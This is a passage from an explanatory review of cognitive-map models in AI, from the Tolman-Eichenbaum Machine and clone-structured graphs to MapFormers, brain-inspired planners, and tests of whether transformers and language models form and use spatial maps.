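The network then uses the new code to retrieve from memory what it observed the last time it had this code, and predicts the same observation. When the real observation arrives, the network combines it with the code by multiplying the activity of 40 of the position units by each of the ten numbers that describe an object. This gives 400 memory units, and the network stores the combination by strengthening the connections between those that are active together. One visit is enough to store a memory. The network can also use an observation to recall earlier positions where it saw the same thing, and use them to correct a position code that has drifted.

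The weights Wₐ change slowly over many environments and come to encode the rules that all those environments share. The memory changes at every step and starts empty in each new environment.

Suppose a trained network enters a new grid of four squares. Coordinates can stand in for its position codes, although the real codes are learned patterns.

| Move | Position code | Observation |
|---|---|---|
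| Start | (0, 0) | Cup |
| East | (1, 0) | Key |
| South | (1, −1) | Shoe |
| West | (0, −1) | Lamp |
| North | (0, 0) | Predicted: cup |

The network has never stepped north from the lamp, so a learner that only stored the links it had travelled could not answer. This network can, because the last move returns its code to (0, 0), and its memory for (0, 0) contains the cup. The number of links that the network can infer without travelling them grows with the size of the grid. The largest square grid that Whittington and colleagues used had 121 squares and 220 links between neighbours. A walk through all the squares can be as short as 120 steps, which leaves 100 links to infer.

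For this to work, different places must have different codes, and every route to a place must produce the same code. In a family tree, the second requirement means that "uncle" must change the code in the same way as "father" followed by "brother", but not as "brother" followed by "father". Given that Bob is Cat's brother and Cat is Fran's mother, the network can then name Fran as Bob's niece.

### New arrangements of known objects

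Whittington and colleagues tested the network on ordered lines of four to six items, family trees of 15 or 31 people, and grids of 61 to 127 places. For each new environment, they placed objects from the same set of 45 at random. The network spent about 2,000 to 5,000 steps in each grid before moving to another.

In its first few environments, the network had to visit a place many times before it could predict what was there. After 200 to 300 grids, it needed only one earlier visit, even if it returned from a different direction. Its accuracy tracked the share of places it had visited rather than the share of links it had travelled. On lines and family trees, it also gave correct answers about pairs it had never seen together.

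This is structural transfer, which the successor methods in the earlier experiments did not attempt. However, the environments were new only in their arrangement. The network had encountered all 45 objects before, each as a noise-free label, and "north" had the same label everywhere. In the ordering task, the action specified how many places to move up or down. The network also did not choose its own moves, so the tests measured prediction, not whether an agent could use the map to reach a goal.

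The model's memory units respond to a particular object at a particular position, so they fire in different places when the objects move. A unit's new firing location tends to be another spot where the same grid-like unit is active. Real place cells also change where they fire, and neuroscientists generally believed that the new locations were random. Whittington and colleagues looked for the model's pattern in existing recordings from rats and mice, and found correlations of 0.32 and 0.27, close to the 0.31 in their model. The result supports the idea that the hippocampus keeps some structural information from one room to the next.

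### Several hidden copies of each observation

In 2021, Dileep George and colleagues used *clone-structured cognitive graphs* to separate structure from content in another way. They started from the fact that different places can look the same. Suppose a walker always goes clockwise around a ring of four rooms painted red, green, blue and green. A learner with one state for each colour cannot predict what follows green, because blue and red follow it equally often.

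A clone-structured graph gives each colour several hidden states, or *clones*. With two clones for green, the learner can store the cycle

red → green 1 → blue → green 2 → red

and every step becomes predictable. No label distinguishes the two green rooms during training, so the learner has to work out which one the walker was in. As *On the Arrow of Inference* (2024) explains, it can do this by alternating between two steps. It uses its current map to predict the observations and estimate the hidden states behind them, then updates the map to fit those estimates. After many rounds, the clones of green take on different roles because this predicts the colours better.

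To reuse the graph, the learner keeps the transitions and learns only which observation belongs to each hidden state. Suppose the walker enters another ring of four rooms, painted yellow, white, black and white. After seeing each room once, the learner can predict that yellow comes next, although it has never seen that step, because the stored cycle closes after four moves. George and colleagues reused the graph learned in one room this way in another with the same layout but different observations, and the agent could plan shortcuts there before it had explored everything.

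This kind of knowledge is more specific than the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine's. A graph of a ring of four is a template for other rings of four, but it can't be used to predict what happens in a ring of five. The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine trained on grids of several sizes and learned rules for moving that apply to all of them. But clones can represent irregular layouts that follow no general rule.

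Clones also make planning more realistic, because an agent in a green room may not know which green room it is in. *Integrating cognitive map learning and active inference for planning in ambiguous environments* (2023) notes that planning methods usually leave out this uncertainty about the current state. It proposes combining clone-structured graphs with active inference, in which an agent chooses actions that it expects to lead to fewer surprises.

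### From fast memory to attention

The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine turned out to have a close relative in mainstream AI. In 2022, Whittington and two colleagues showed that a version of it is a transformer. The link is easiest to see in a simplified memory that stores the sum of all past observations x, each multiplied by the position code g at the time:

M = Σₛ xₛgₛᵀ

(M is a memory here, not the successor representation.) If the network looks up its present code gₜ, it gets

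Mgₜ = Σₛ (gₛ · gₜ)xₛ

The retrieved memory is a blend of past observations, each weighted by how closely its position code matches the present one. A transformer's *attention* computes almost the same thing. It compares a query from the present with a key from each earlier moment, turns the matches into weights that add up to 1, and uses these to average the stored contents. When the queries and keys are position codes, attention can recall what was observed at a given position.

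An ordinary transformer's position codes represent each word's position in the text, so the fifth word has the code for 5, whatever the first four words were. In the transformer version of the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, the agent's actions update the code, so two distant moments in a sequence have the same code if the agent was in the same location at both.

In *MapFormers*, Rambaud, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) name two weaknesses of these models: someone has to specify the set of actions in advance, and the network must apply the action tables one after another. The network therefore can't process all parts of a sequence at once, which is what makes large transformers practical to train.

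### Adding up angles

Rambaud and colleagues' alternative, first released in November 2025 and since revised, represents a position as a set of angles. The network learns how much each token in the sequence adds to these angles. An action such as "east" should turn one angle forwards and "west" should turn it back by the same amount, while an observation such as "cup" should change nothing. The position at any moment is the running total of these changes, which a computer can calculate for the whole sequence in parallel because the order of addition doesn't matter.

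If each step east or west in the grid of four squares turns one angle by 90 degrees, and each step north or south turns another, both angles return to zero after steps east, south, west and north. The match between two positions can be scored as the sum of the cosines of their angle differences. The present position then scores 2 against the cup, 1 each against the key and the lamp, and 0 against the shoe. Multiplying these scores by five before converting them to weights puts about 99% of the attention weight on the cup.

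With turns of 90 degrees per step, a position four squares away would look identical because the angle would have gone full circle. Smaller turns avoid this but make neighbouring squares hard to tell apart. The networks therefore use many angles with different learned speeds. If one angle turns by 90 degrees per step and another by 10, the same square scores 2, a neighbour about 0.98 and a square four steps away about 1.77. Grid cells with different spacings could solve the same problem in the brain.

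One version, MapWM, models working memory and rotates the queries and keys of an ordinary transformer by the running totals. If every token turned the angles by the same fixed amount, this would be RoPE, a common way of encoding word positions in language models. The other version, MapEM, models episodic memory. It calculates content and position matches separately, then multiplies them.

### Longer walks and deeper brackets

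Rambaud and colleagues tested both MapFormers on three artificial tasks. In the first, the network had to copy a sequence while leaving out blanks. It was trained on sequences of 128 symbols mixed with 128 blanks. When tested with 256 blanks, a transformer with RoPE fell from 100% accuracy to 22%, while both MapFormers stayed at 100%. CoPE and PathAtt, two earlier methods that, like MapFormers, let the content of a sequence determine its position codes, also stayed at 100%, so this kind of filtering does not require a cognitive map.

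The second task was navigation on a grid 64 squares wide. Many squares were empty, and the rest each held one of 16 possible objects. Each sequence alternated between moves and observations, but the tokens were not marked as one or the other. Objects were placed at random, so the researchers scored only returns to squares the network had already visited. They also tested shorter walks on smaller grids with fewer empty squares, and walks twice as long on grids twice as wide with more empty squares.

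| Network | As in training | Smaller and denser | Larger and sparser |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE, four layers | 82% | 87% | 68% |
| CoPE, four layers | 76% | 86% | 70% |
| PathAtt, one layer | 64% | 70% | 53% |
| MapWM, one dimension of movement | 66% | 74% | 62% |
| MapWM, two dimensions of movement | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| MapEM | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The MapFormers had only one layer. Since the arrangement of objects is random, even the first column tests whether a network can apply what it has learned about movement to an unfamiliar arrangement. The last column adds longer routes and a larger space.

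The learned movements were as intended. Observations barely changed the position, opposite moves had opposite effects, and the network had learned on its own which tokens were moves. However, MapWM's large lead in two dimensions depends on its designers having chosen a form of movement that suits a plane. When Rambaud and colleagues allowed each token to describe movement in only one dimension (fourth row), MapWM did no better than its competitors, although that version had scored 100% on a one-dimensional track. PathAtt had also solved the track almost perfectly, with 98% on the longest walks, but its way of combining moves does not suit a plane.

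Rotations are also useful outside transformers. Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, updates its internal state in a way that cannot represent rotations. When Rambaud and colleagues added them, its accuracy rose from 38% to 84% on short walks and from 30% to 71% on walks twice as long as those in training. The MapFormers still did better, with 100% on both.

The third task used sequences of round and square brackets. At each point, the network had to identify which brackets could come next, so it had to keep track of the most recent unclosed bracket. MapFormers were trained on sequences of 32 brackets with up to four levels of nesting. With a single layer, they remained accurate on sequences four times as long and with up to eight more levels. The other transformers needed a second layer to learn the training sequences and still failed on longer and deeper ones.

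Rambaud and colleagues found that the network treats an opening bracket as a step in one direction and the matching closing bracket as a step back, with a separate direction for each type of bracket. They conclude that the position code contains the whole stack of open brackets. The position code alone cannot contain the stack, because it does not record the order in which brackets were opened. "([" and "[(" lead to the same position but need different closing brackets, so the network must also use the brackets themselves.

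Ignoring the order of moves causes more trouble in family trees, where a mother's brother and a brother's mother are different people. MapFormers can learn such structures with a richer set of rotations, but then the order of multiplication matters, so the network has to process the moves one by one and loses its speed advantage over the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine. The main comparison leaves out that machine and clone-structured graphs because neither can train in parallel, so it provides no evidence that MapFormers generalise better than these older designs.

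To test the method at a larger scale, the researchers trained a 12-layer MapWM on about 100 billion tokens of web text. Its perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, was 18.79, compared with 19.14 for the same network with RoPE, an improvement of about 2% averaged over five runs. A test of grammar showed no clear benefit. Ordinary text has no obvious equivalent of "north" and "south", so tracking position may help little.

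### Movements taken from video

A network that receives symbols such as "cup" and "north" as input has little perception left to do. In *Structure Abstraction and Generalization in a Hippocampal-Entorhinal Inspired World Model*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) instead trained a network on videos of people handling objects, without labels for the actions. An existing image encoder, which was not trained further, converted each frame into numbers. The network then formed a detailed description of the scene, modelled on the hippocampus, and a more compressed one, modelled on the entorhinal cortex.

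Another component summarises the change in the compressed description between two frames as a shorter code, z. To predict the next frame, the network uses z to shift the current description, then decodes the result into an image. Each number in the description behaves like a position on a ring, so shifts add up as they do in models of grid cells.

Because z describes a change rather than a scene, the researchers could take it from one video and apply it to another. They extracted the rotation of a yellow apple, gave the network one picture of a red apple, and got a sequence in which the red apple turned. They did the same with hand movements in different scenes. Errors accumulated in longer sequences, and the red apple gradually became too bright.

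Zhang and colleagues also compared their network with three others that infer actions from video. On COIL-100, a collection of photographs of rotating objects that the network had not trained on, its error over eight steps was 0.27 on a measure of visual difference, compared with 0.39 to 0.47 for the others. In a simulated kitchen, two of the three produced almost still images, and Zhang's network beat the third. It did worse in more artificial settings, such as a simple simulation of a robot pushing a T-shaped block.

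The researchers removed parts of the network to test whether separating the two descriptions mattered. They measured how well a simple classifier could distinguish rotation, movement and scaling using only z, and how large the network's errors were when it applied z to a different object.

| Version | Type of change identified from z | Visual error after transfer, one step | Visual error after transfer, whole sequence |
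|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 91% | 0.120 | 0.156 |
| Without ring-like shifts | 88% | 0.149 | 0.177 |
| Image encoder and simple predictor only | 85% | 0.158 | 0.177 |

The full network did best in every column. The version without ring-like shifts was only moderately worse at transfer by these figures, although Zhang and colleagues write that it "fails completely". The simplest version identified changes more accurately than all three competing networks, the best of which reached 83%, so much of the ability to describe a change separately from the object must come from the encoder and the training method.

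The network transfers only a single movement here, which is less than a map. It did not have to infer an unseen link or recognise a familiar layout in a new building. Its compressed description also closely reflects how an object looks. When an object looks the same after half a turn, the description traces the same loop twice per full turn, so it does not distinguish the two orientations. A clone-structured graph would give them separate states, as it does with the two green rooms.

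The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine can reuse its abstract map in environments that share a structure, and only has to refill its memory. Zhang and colleagues are therefore wrong to claim that it has to relearn the map in every environment. They more fairly criticise both it and clone-structured graphs for being unable to extract a structure from continuous, realistic scenes.

### A planner that heads towards the goal

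In August 2026, news reports described a brain-inspired AI system that could plan without searching through every possibility. Adrien (2026), in *Une IA inspirée du cerveau sait planifier sans tout recalculer*, wrote that it could assemble new strategies from components it already had, without relearning everything. The reports were based on *Neural sampling from cognitive maps enables goal-directed imagination and planning* by Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026).

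The planner gives each state a list of numbers, s, and learns how each action a changes it. The predicted next state is

s′ = s + Va

where V is a table with one learned change per action. A second table, W, works backwards from a change to the actions that could have caused it. To reach a goal s*, the planner calculates W(s* − s), which gives every action a score for how well it points towards the goal. It rules out impossible actions, adds some random noise, takes the action with the highest score and repeats the process from the predicted state. The noise leads to a different route on each attempt, and the planner can then choose among them.

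*Local prediction-learning in high-dimensional spaces enables neural networks to plan* (Stöckl, Yang and Maass, 2024) had already introduced this sense of direction. Its planner observed the result of each action before choosing the next, whereas the newer version can plan a whole route in advance.

Lin and colleagues tested the planner on three problems. In an open square, it learned W from a walk that avoided one quarter of the area, then generated routes through that quarter. The quarter was not entirely unknown to the planner, because the researchers had supplied simulated grid cells that already gave every location a code. The planner only had to learn which changes in the code correspond to which moves. It also avoided new obstacles without retraining, because a separate rule pushed it away from them. Lin and colleagues note that a U-shaped obstacle can still trap it unless they increase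 the noise.

The second problem was to find short routes through random networks of 32 to 160 nodes. The planner's routes were close to the shortest, though somewhat less so in larger networks. It visited far fewer nodes than three exact search methods and needed almost no extra time when the goal changed. But this comparison leaves out the learning of the map, which took 1,000 practice walks. For the largest networks, describing the nodes alone takes 800,000 numbers, while a table of the best next step for every pair of nodes would need 25,600 entries and could also be read immediately. A random network has no regular structure to carry over to another, so the test shows only transfer to new goals.

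The third problem is the most interesting for generalisation. The planner received a black silhouette on a ten-by-ten grid and had to take it apart using eight kinds of small block. It learned from 18,000 silhouettes made of five blocks, then was tested on 2,000 made of eight blocks. It succeeded almost every time, even with few attempts, and with fewer than 20 it did much better than a deep reinforcement learner and a method that searched several steps ahead with a model. It could also stop at a partly dismantled shape or build a new one, since adding a block is the reverse of removing it.

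None of the test silhouettes had appeared in training, so the test changed more than the goal. However, the blocks, the grid and the 664 possible removals were the same as in training. The state was the image, one number per pixel, and the learned effect of an action was to subtract a block's pixels. At every imagined step, the planner received a list of the blocks that still fitted.

The designers also built in a preference for removing pixels with empty neighbours. In a solid square, a corner pixel has two empty neighbours and a central one has none, so the planner tends to remove protruding parts first. This is sensible because fewer blocks fit there, but the planner did not discover it. Lin and colleagues gave the competing methods the same rule against impossible removals but do not describe giving them this preference, so the preference may explain part of the gap.

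The planner learns with simple local rules that could run on small, energy-efficient chips. Wolfgang Maass, one of the planner's designers, describes the work as "still at a relatively early stage" in AlphaGalileo's press release *Brain-inspired AI developed by TU Graz is capable of flexible planning and problem-solving*. The release lists robots and autonomous vehicles as possible long-term uses, but the three problems involve no camera images or physical robots.

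### Familiar labels and unfamiliar worlds

The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine and the MapFormers come closest to the kind of transfer in the earlier example of three new states, X, Y and Z, where the hard part was recognising that the new states formed a line. Whittington and colleagues did not test this recognition, because they trained the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine separately for each kind of structure, with a different set of actions each time. It therefore never had to infer whether its environment was a grid, a line or a family tree. MapFormers learn which tokens are moves, but only after long training with those tokens. If a new environment replaced "north" with an unknown word, a MapFormer would have no movement associated with that word.

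People in the experiment by Mark and colleagues had less information, since they saw pairs of pictures without labels for the links. Their scores were low, but the task required them to work out the arrangement as well as reuse it. A comparable test for a machine would give it unlabelled moves from several kinds of structure and measure how soon it began to predict links it had not seen. Clone-structured graphs could in principle predict such links by comparing the new sequence with each stored graph, if one of them had the right shape.

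None of these models stores a successor representation. The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine and the MapFormers carry the effect of single moves into a new environment and combine moves as needed to obtain long-range knowledge. This fits the results with changed layouts, where a planner that used single steps coped with new mazes better than a successor method that had no way to recognise them. An agent could still combine the two approaches by using a reusable position code to find its way in a new building and then learning long-range predictions for the routes it takes often. Whittington and colleagues point to a related proposal that extends the eigenvector theory of grid cells to successor features.

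The strongest results come from the simplest environments. MapFormers are almost perfect on grids of up to 128 by 128 squares, where a step east has the same effect everywhere and each object has its own symbol. The gain on web text is small, and the video model transfers movements but has no map of places. A direct way to connect these results would be to film walks through buildings with the same floor plan but different furniture, and have a model predict the view after a turn that closes a loop for the first time. The model would have to infer the movements from the images, recognise the floor plan and store what was seen earlier, all without labels.

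## Whether ordinary deep networks already do this

Designers need a special architecture for cognitive maps only if ordinary networks do not form such maps themselves. In 2022, Stoewer and colleagues hoped to overcome "the limitations of contemporary deep learning" and cited four works on those limitations. Three share an author with the 2022 paper and deal with particular techniques, such as building known mathematical operations into a network. Only the fourth, *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* by the psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), makes a general case against deep learning.

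### Three complaints from 2018

Marcus lists ten problems with deep learning, one of which is the amount of data it needs. As an example, Marcus invents the word "schmister" for a sister between the ages of 10 and 21. Anyone who hears this definition can say at once whether they have a schmister. The networks of 2018 could not learn a concept from a definition, and worked best with thousands to billions of examples.

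Deep networks can also transfer poorly. A network that played the Atari game Breakout well failed when researchers at the company Vicarious changed the height of the paddle or put a wall in the middle of the screen. When Robin Jia and Percy Liang inserted distracting sentences into the passages of a reading test, the average accuracy of sixteen systems fell from 75% to 36%.

Marcus traces many of these problems to failure outside the range of the training data. In 1997, Marcus trained small networks to repeat binary numbers, using only even numbers. The networks could repeat some even numbers they had not seen, but when given 15 they output 14. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the output unit for the last digit had never been on during training, and the networks had learned to leave it off.

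A successor representation has a similar weakness, because its table, M, contains nothing useful about a state the agent has never visited. So even if Marcus was right about deep learning, M alone would not have solved the problem.

### What general-purpose models have overtaken

Current language models can use "schmister" correctly once they have read the definition. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) describes this ability as temporarily adopting new behaviour from examples or descriptions in the prompt. It also cites models' great progress on tasks that once seemed out of reach, including competition mathematics and expert-level science. But models still need a lot of data, because they can learn a word from one sentence only after training on an enormous amount of text.

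It is harder to say how far transfer has improved, because language models have trained on text about most of the many subjects they can handle. When a model has to navigate a layout described in the prompt, its performance may depend on the layout's shape. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites tests from 2024, well before today's models, in which accuracy varied strongly between structures such as grids, rings and trees.

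Some networks trained on a narrow set of data still extrapolate poorly. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes models from 2025 that learned to predict the orbits of planets accurately, but the force laws implicit in their predictions, unlike Newton's, did not carry over to new physics tasks.

### Rooms and chests in a prompt

Momennejad's 2017 experiment with people changed either the rewards or the connections between images. In *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (2023), Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues rewrote this and similar experiments as text to test eight language models, including GPT-4. The tests used six graphs, whose nodes could be rooms, people or objects.

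In the simplest version, a lobby leads to rooms 1 and 2. Room 1 leads to room 3 and then to room 5, where a chest contains 10 dollars. Room 2 leads to room 4 and then to room 6, where a chest contains 50 dollars. The prompt then changes the connections so that room 3 leads to room 6 and room 4 leads to room 5. The model should switch its choice from room 2 to room 1.

On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4 averaged 0.99 when the goal was one step away, 0.82 at two steps and 0.55 at three. It scored 0.67 when rewards changed, 0.60 when connections changed and 0.21 when new rewards called for a new policy. A learner that relied on M alone should pass only the test with changed rewards, which does not match GPT-4's scores. However, the shape of the graph affected scores more than any other factor, so small differences between averages mean little.

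The models did worst on graphs with dense clusters. When asked for the shortest path to a node one cluster away, GPT-4 failed all 30 attempts at the least random setting and succeeded at most 10% of the time at other settings. The models invented links, took long detours or looped. The researchers concluded that language models "need a hippocampus and prefrontal cortex", meaning added components for memory and planning.

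GPT-4 could still list correctly which rooms were connected. It could not reliably combine those connections into a route, which suggests a problem with planning as much as with the map. Prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning raised its score for finding shortcuts from 0.56 to 1.00, though its score for shortcuts by teleportation fell from 0.54 to 0.50. The study did not compare the models with people, and all eight models are now several generations old. *Agentic Large Language Models* presents the result as a failure of the frontier models of that time.

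### A transformer that learned Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network could work out a map from directions alone, without a prompt describing the map in words. They converted Manhattan into a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets and generated routes across it, each with a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north, north-east, east". They trained ordinary transformers to predict the next turn, some on shortest paths, some on shortest paths through a map with slightly altered distances, and others on random walks.

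All the networks predicted a legal turn almost every time, and the one trained on shortest paths found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places. But legal moves are weak evidence of a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that is 1,000 rows high and continues until the board is full. A program with no information about the board, which picks one of the seven columns at random, makes a legal move more than 99% of the time because columns are rarely full.

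They therefore used a stricter test. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations are legal after both. A perfect map scores 1. The network trained on shortest paths scored 0.10, the one trained on altered shortest paths scored 0.05, and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50. The map that the researchers drew from the random-walk network's routes contained streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets.

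Detours exposed the same weakness. Vafa and colleagues randomly replaced some of the network's moves with the legal turn to which it had assigned the lowest probability. When each move had a 1% chance of being replaced, the shortest-path network completed 66% of its trips, but when the chance was 10%, it completed only 6%. The random-walk network still completed 51% when the chance was 75%. The researchers concluded that the networks were far from having recovered the street map.

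Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) reached a different conclusion in *World Modeling in Transformers* by examining the activity inside the random-walk network. They found a distinct pattern for each intersection, and for 99.6% of intersections, the pattern let them detect the taxi's presence at least 90% of the time. The network also used these patterns to choose its moves. When the researchers subtracted the pattern for the taxi's true position and added that of another intersection near the goal, the network chose the right move for the new position in 93% of 200 tests. Adding the pattern of a random intersection worked only 8% of the time. A separate signal indicated the direction of the destination.

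The map was therefore largely correct, but the network sometimes misidentified its position on it. The network stores thousands of overlapping patterns in a small part of its activity, so when the signal for the true position weakens, the pattern for another intersection can become dominant. The network then makes a move that is legal at that intersection but not at the true one. This happened mostly on long trips that were still far from their destination, which made up 0.1% of cases in training and 5.4% in the test. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) had already adjusted the test trips so that they did not require longer planning than the training trips.

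To confirm their explanation, Beckmann and colleagues kept reinforcing the correct position during the tests. The share of ordinary rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, the share of trips completed despite detours from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the score for matching continuations from 0.52 to 0.69. The reinforcement removed about two thirds of the illegal rides but only a quarter of the detour failures. Position errors therefore cause some of the fragility, but correcting them in this way did not make the network robust.

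These detours are also milder than Tolman's. The experimenters forced the taxi off its route but left every street open, so the old map remained valid. An agent with a complete successor table would never lose track of its position in such a test because it normally receives its current state as an input, whereas the taxi network had to infer its position from a list of turns.

### Variety mattered more than size

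Beckmann and colleagues also compared networks trained on different routes. In the table, an intersection counts as recognised if the researchers could identify it from the network's activity at least 90% of the time.

| Training routes | Adjustable weights | Intersections recognised | Trips completed despite detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 89 million | 12.7% | 0.0% |
| Altered shortest paths | 1.5 billion | 17.1% | 0.2% |
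| Random walks | 1.5 billion | 99.6% | 63.1% |
| Random walks, deeper and narrower than the first network | 88 million | 99.7% | 77.5% |
| The same, also trained to predict its own next internal state | 88 million | 99.9% | 78.5% |

The random walks were both more numerous and more varied, with 91 million routes compared with 2.9 million shortest paths. But there were 31 million altered shortest paths, and they produced hardly any improvement even with a much larger network. Among the networks trained on random walks, the smaller ones handled detours better. Predicting the next internal state gave the network a more accurate record of which streets connect, but had little effect on how well it handled detours.

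The random walks that provided this variety contained 4.7 billion tokens, or roughly 480,000 for every street in the graph. Marcus's complaint about data therefore still holds for a network trained from scratch.

The board game Othello shows the same contrast between varied and purposeful data. Vafa and colleagues found that a network trained on artificial games played almost perfectly after forced moves, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and Spens (2025) trained versions of GPT-2 on small grids. The network that learned from random exploration formed a map of the space, whereas those that learned from shortest paths kept relying on the directions in their input. Later training on exploration helped a shortest-path network generalise better but did not change its method.

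### Maps that form while a model reads

The taxi network learned a single, unchanging map of Manhattan during training, but a language model can form a map of something new while it reads a prompt. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed unrelated words such as "apple" and "bird" at random on a grid. They then gave Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, a list of the words along a random walk across the grid. As the list grew longer, the model's internal patterns for the words came to form the same grid.

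To measure this, the researchers added up the squared distances between the patterns of each pair of linked words, so a low total means that linked words lie close together. Suppose that four words form a ring and their patterns lie at the corners of a square with sides of length 1. If the words are in the right order, the total is 4. If two neighbouring words swap places, two of the links run diagonally and the total is 6. In the experiments, the total reached its minimum shortly before the model became good at naming a valid next word. Copying a word's neighbours from earlier in the prompt could not explain why accuracy rose slowly at first and then fast.

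The result is mathematically linked to successor representations. On a ring, the smoothest arrangement that keeps the words apart uses the cosine and sine of each word's angle, the same two features that let a forward-backward agent reach any state on a ring. A network could get close to this arrangement just by repeatedly averaging each word's pattern with those of its neighbours, so the similarity does not show that the model calculates M.

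When Park and colleagues put the days of the week in a new order around a ring, the usual order still dominated the model's patterns, and the new order appeared in weaker components. But with enough examples, the model followed the new order.

Lepori and colleagues tested whether models can use such maps for anything else. They gave four open models a walk over 16 or 25 words. When the models had to continue the walk immediately, they reliably named a valid next word. When the walk was in the user's message and the models had to continue it in their reply, the only difference was a few formatting tokens between the walk and the answer. The models struggled in this second setup, although their internal maps were at least as accurate.

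A harder task added pairs of words that followed a rule, such as "the second word is two squares below the first", and asked the model to apply the rule to a new word. On the four-by-four grid, the models got about 40% right. Some scored above 75% when the prompt gave the words' coordinates, so they could learn the rule. They also had a map of the words but seldom used it for this task. Leading models that write out their reasoning did better but were still unreliable. These results, which Lepori and colleagues published in February 2026, do not cover the strongest models of late 2026.

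Writing out the map may help for the same reason. *How language models extrapolate outside the training data* (2024) compared ways of planning routes on grids described in text. Models that reasoned with an explicit cognitive map could handle larger grids than those in training, while models that reasoned conventionally could not. The method needed no special architecture, but it did need special training, since none of the general-purpose models in the study could learn it from a few examples in the prompt.

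### A forager that keeps track of its position

Agents can also learn to find their way in new places without an explicit model. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained a model-free agent with a recurrent network to survive in simulated landscapes, each with a new layout. The agent had to eat, drink, sleep and avoid predators on a 96 by 96 grid, but could see only the 9 by 11 squares around it. In test landscapes, with its weights fixed, the agent first explored in widening loops and later returned directly to places where it had found food.

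The researchers could estimate the agent's past and future positions from its network activity, up to 50 to 100 steps in either direction, after adding a second training objective that rewarded the network for predicting the agent's position. Without this objective, their estimates were no better than chance, and the agent did worse in large landscapes, though not in small ones. The results are therefore weaker evidence than the researchers suggest when they describe this as planning that arises "purely through emergent dynamics".

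A prediction of future position does not have to involve planning. An agent with regular habits will usually be in a predictable place 50 steps from now, and a successor representation records this kind of information about one policy. To show that the agent plans, researchers would need evidence that it compares routes before choosing one.

Its behaviour in new layouts is still notable, because many of the successor methods studied in small mazes were never tested on a new layout. However, the landscapes always had the same size and orientation, so the agent could reuse one coordinate system.

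### Scale or built-in structure

Proponents of scaling expect any large network trained on sufficiently varied data to develop map-like structure, which would make special architectures unnecessary. The taxi experiments support the emphasis on data, since an ordinary transformer formed an accurate map of Manhattan without having one built in. However, a network with 88 million weights handled detours better than one with 1.5 billion, so the experiments do not support the expectation that larger networks do better.

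Those who favour built-in structure reply that emergent maps are incoherent and break under detours. Beckmann and colleagues have largely refuted the claim of incoherence for the random-walk network, but its performance did break down under detours. Lepori and colleagues found a similar gap between having a map and using it. The implications for design are less clear, because several remedies left the architecture unchanged. Varied routes helped the taxi network, an extra objective helped the forager, and explicit maps helped language models on larger grids. All of these push a network to track its position, as the special architectures also do.

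A specialised architecture has its clearest advantage when the space is larger than in training. On larger and emptier grids, the ordinary transformers that Rambaud and colleagues tested performed much worse than their MapFormers. But these were small networks trained only on that task, so we can't infer how a large general-purpose model would perform.

The taxi network's map also covers only one city, a limit that neither side addresses. Its patterns stand for particular intersections in Manhattan, much as the rows of M stand for particular states, and the experiments did not test whether those patterns would be useful in Boston. An accurate map of one city therefore does not amount to structural transfer. Llama came closer, since it formed a map of an arrangement of words it had never seen, but forming the map did not mean that a model could use it for a new task.

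### What the makers of leading systems disclose

If a leading system contained a successor representation or a map modelled on the hippocampus, outsiders might not know. In 2023, for example, Momennejad and colleagues could not examine GPT-4's architecture or training data. Companies disclose more about models whose weights anyone can download. Meta's technical report on Llama 3 and Google's on Gemma 3, the model families that Park and Lepori studied, describe transformers and mention neither component. The robot controller BFM-Zero contains a forward-backward representation, but it is a research system for controlling one kind of body, not a general-purpose model.

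Even a complete set of descriptions without such a component would establish only that engineers had reached present abilities without deliberately adding one. The networks could still have learned something equivalent, as the taxi network learned its map. The component could also still be useful, because companies also choose designs for how efficiently they train. The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine is at a disadvantage here, however well it generalises, because it processes moves one at a time. Finding the component in a leading system would be good evidence of its value only if the company had also tested the system without it.
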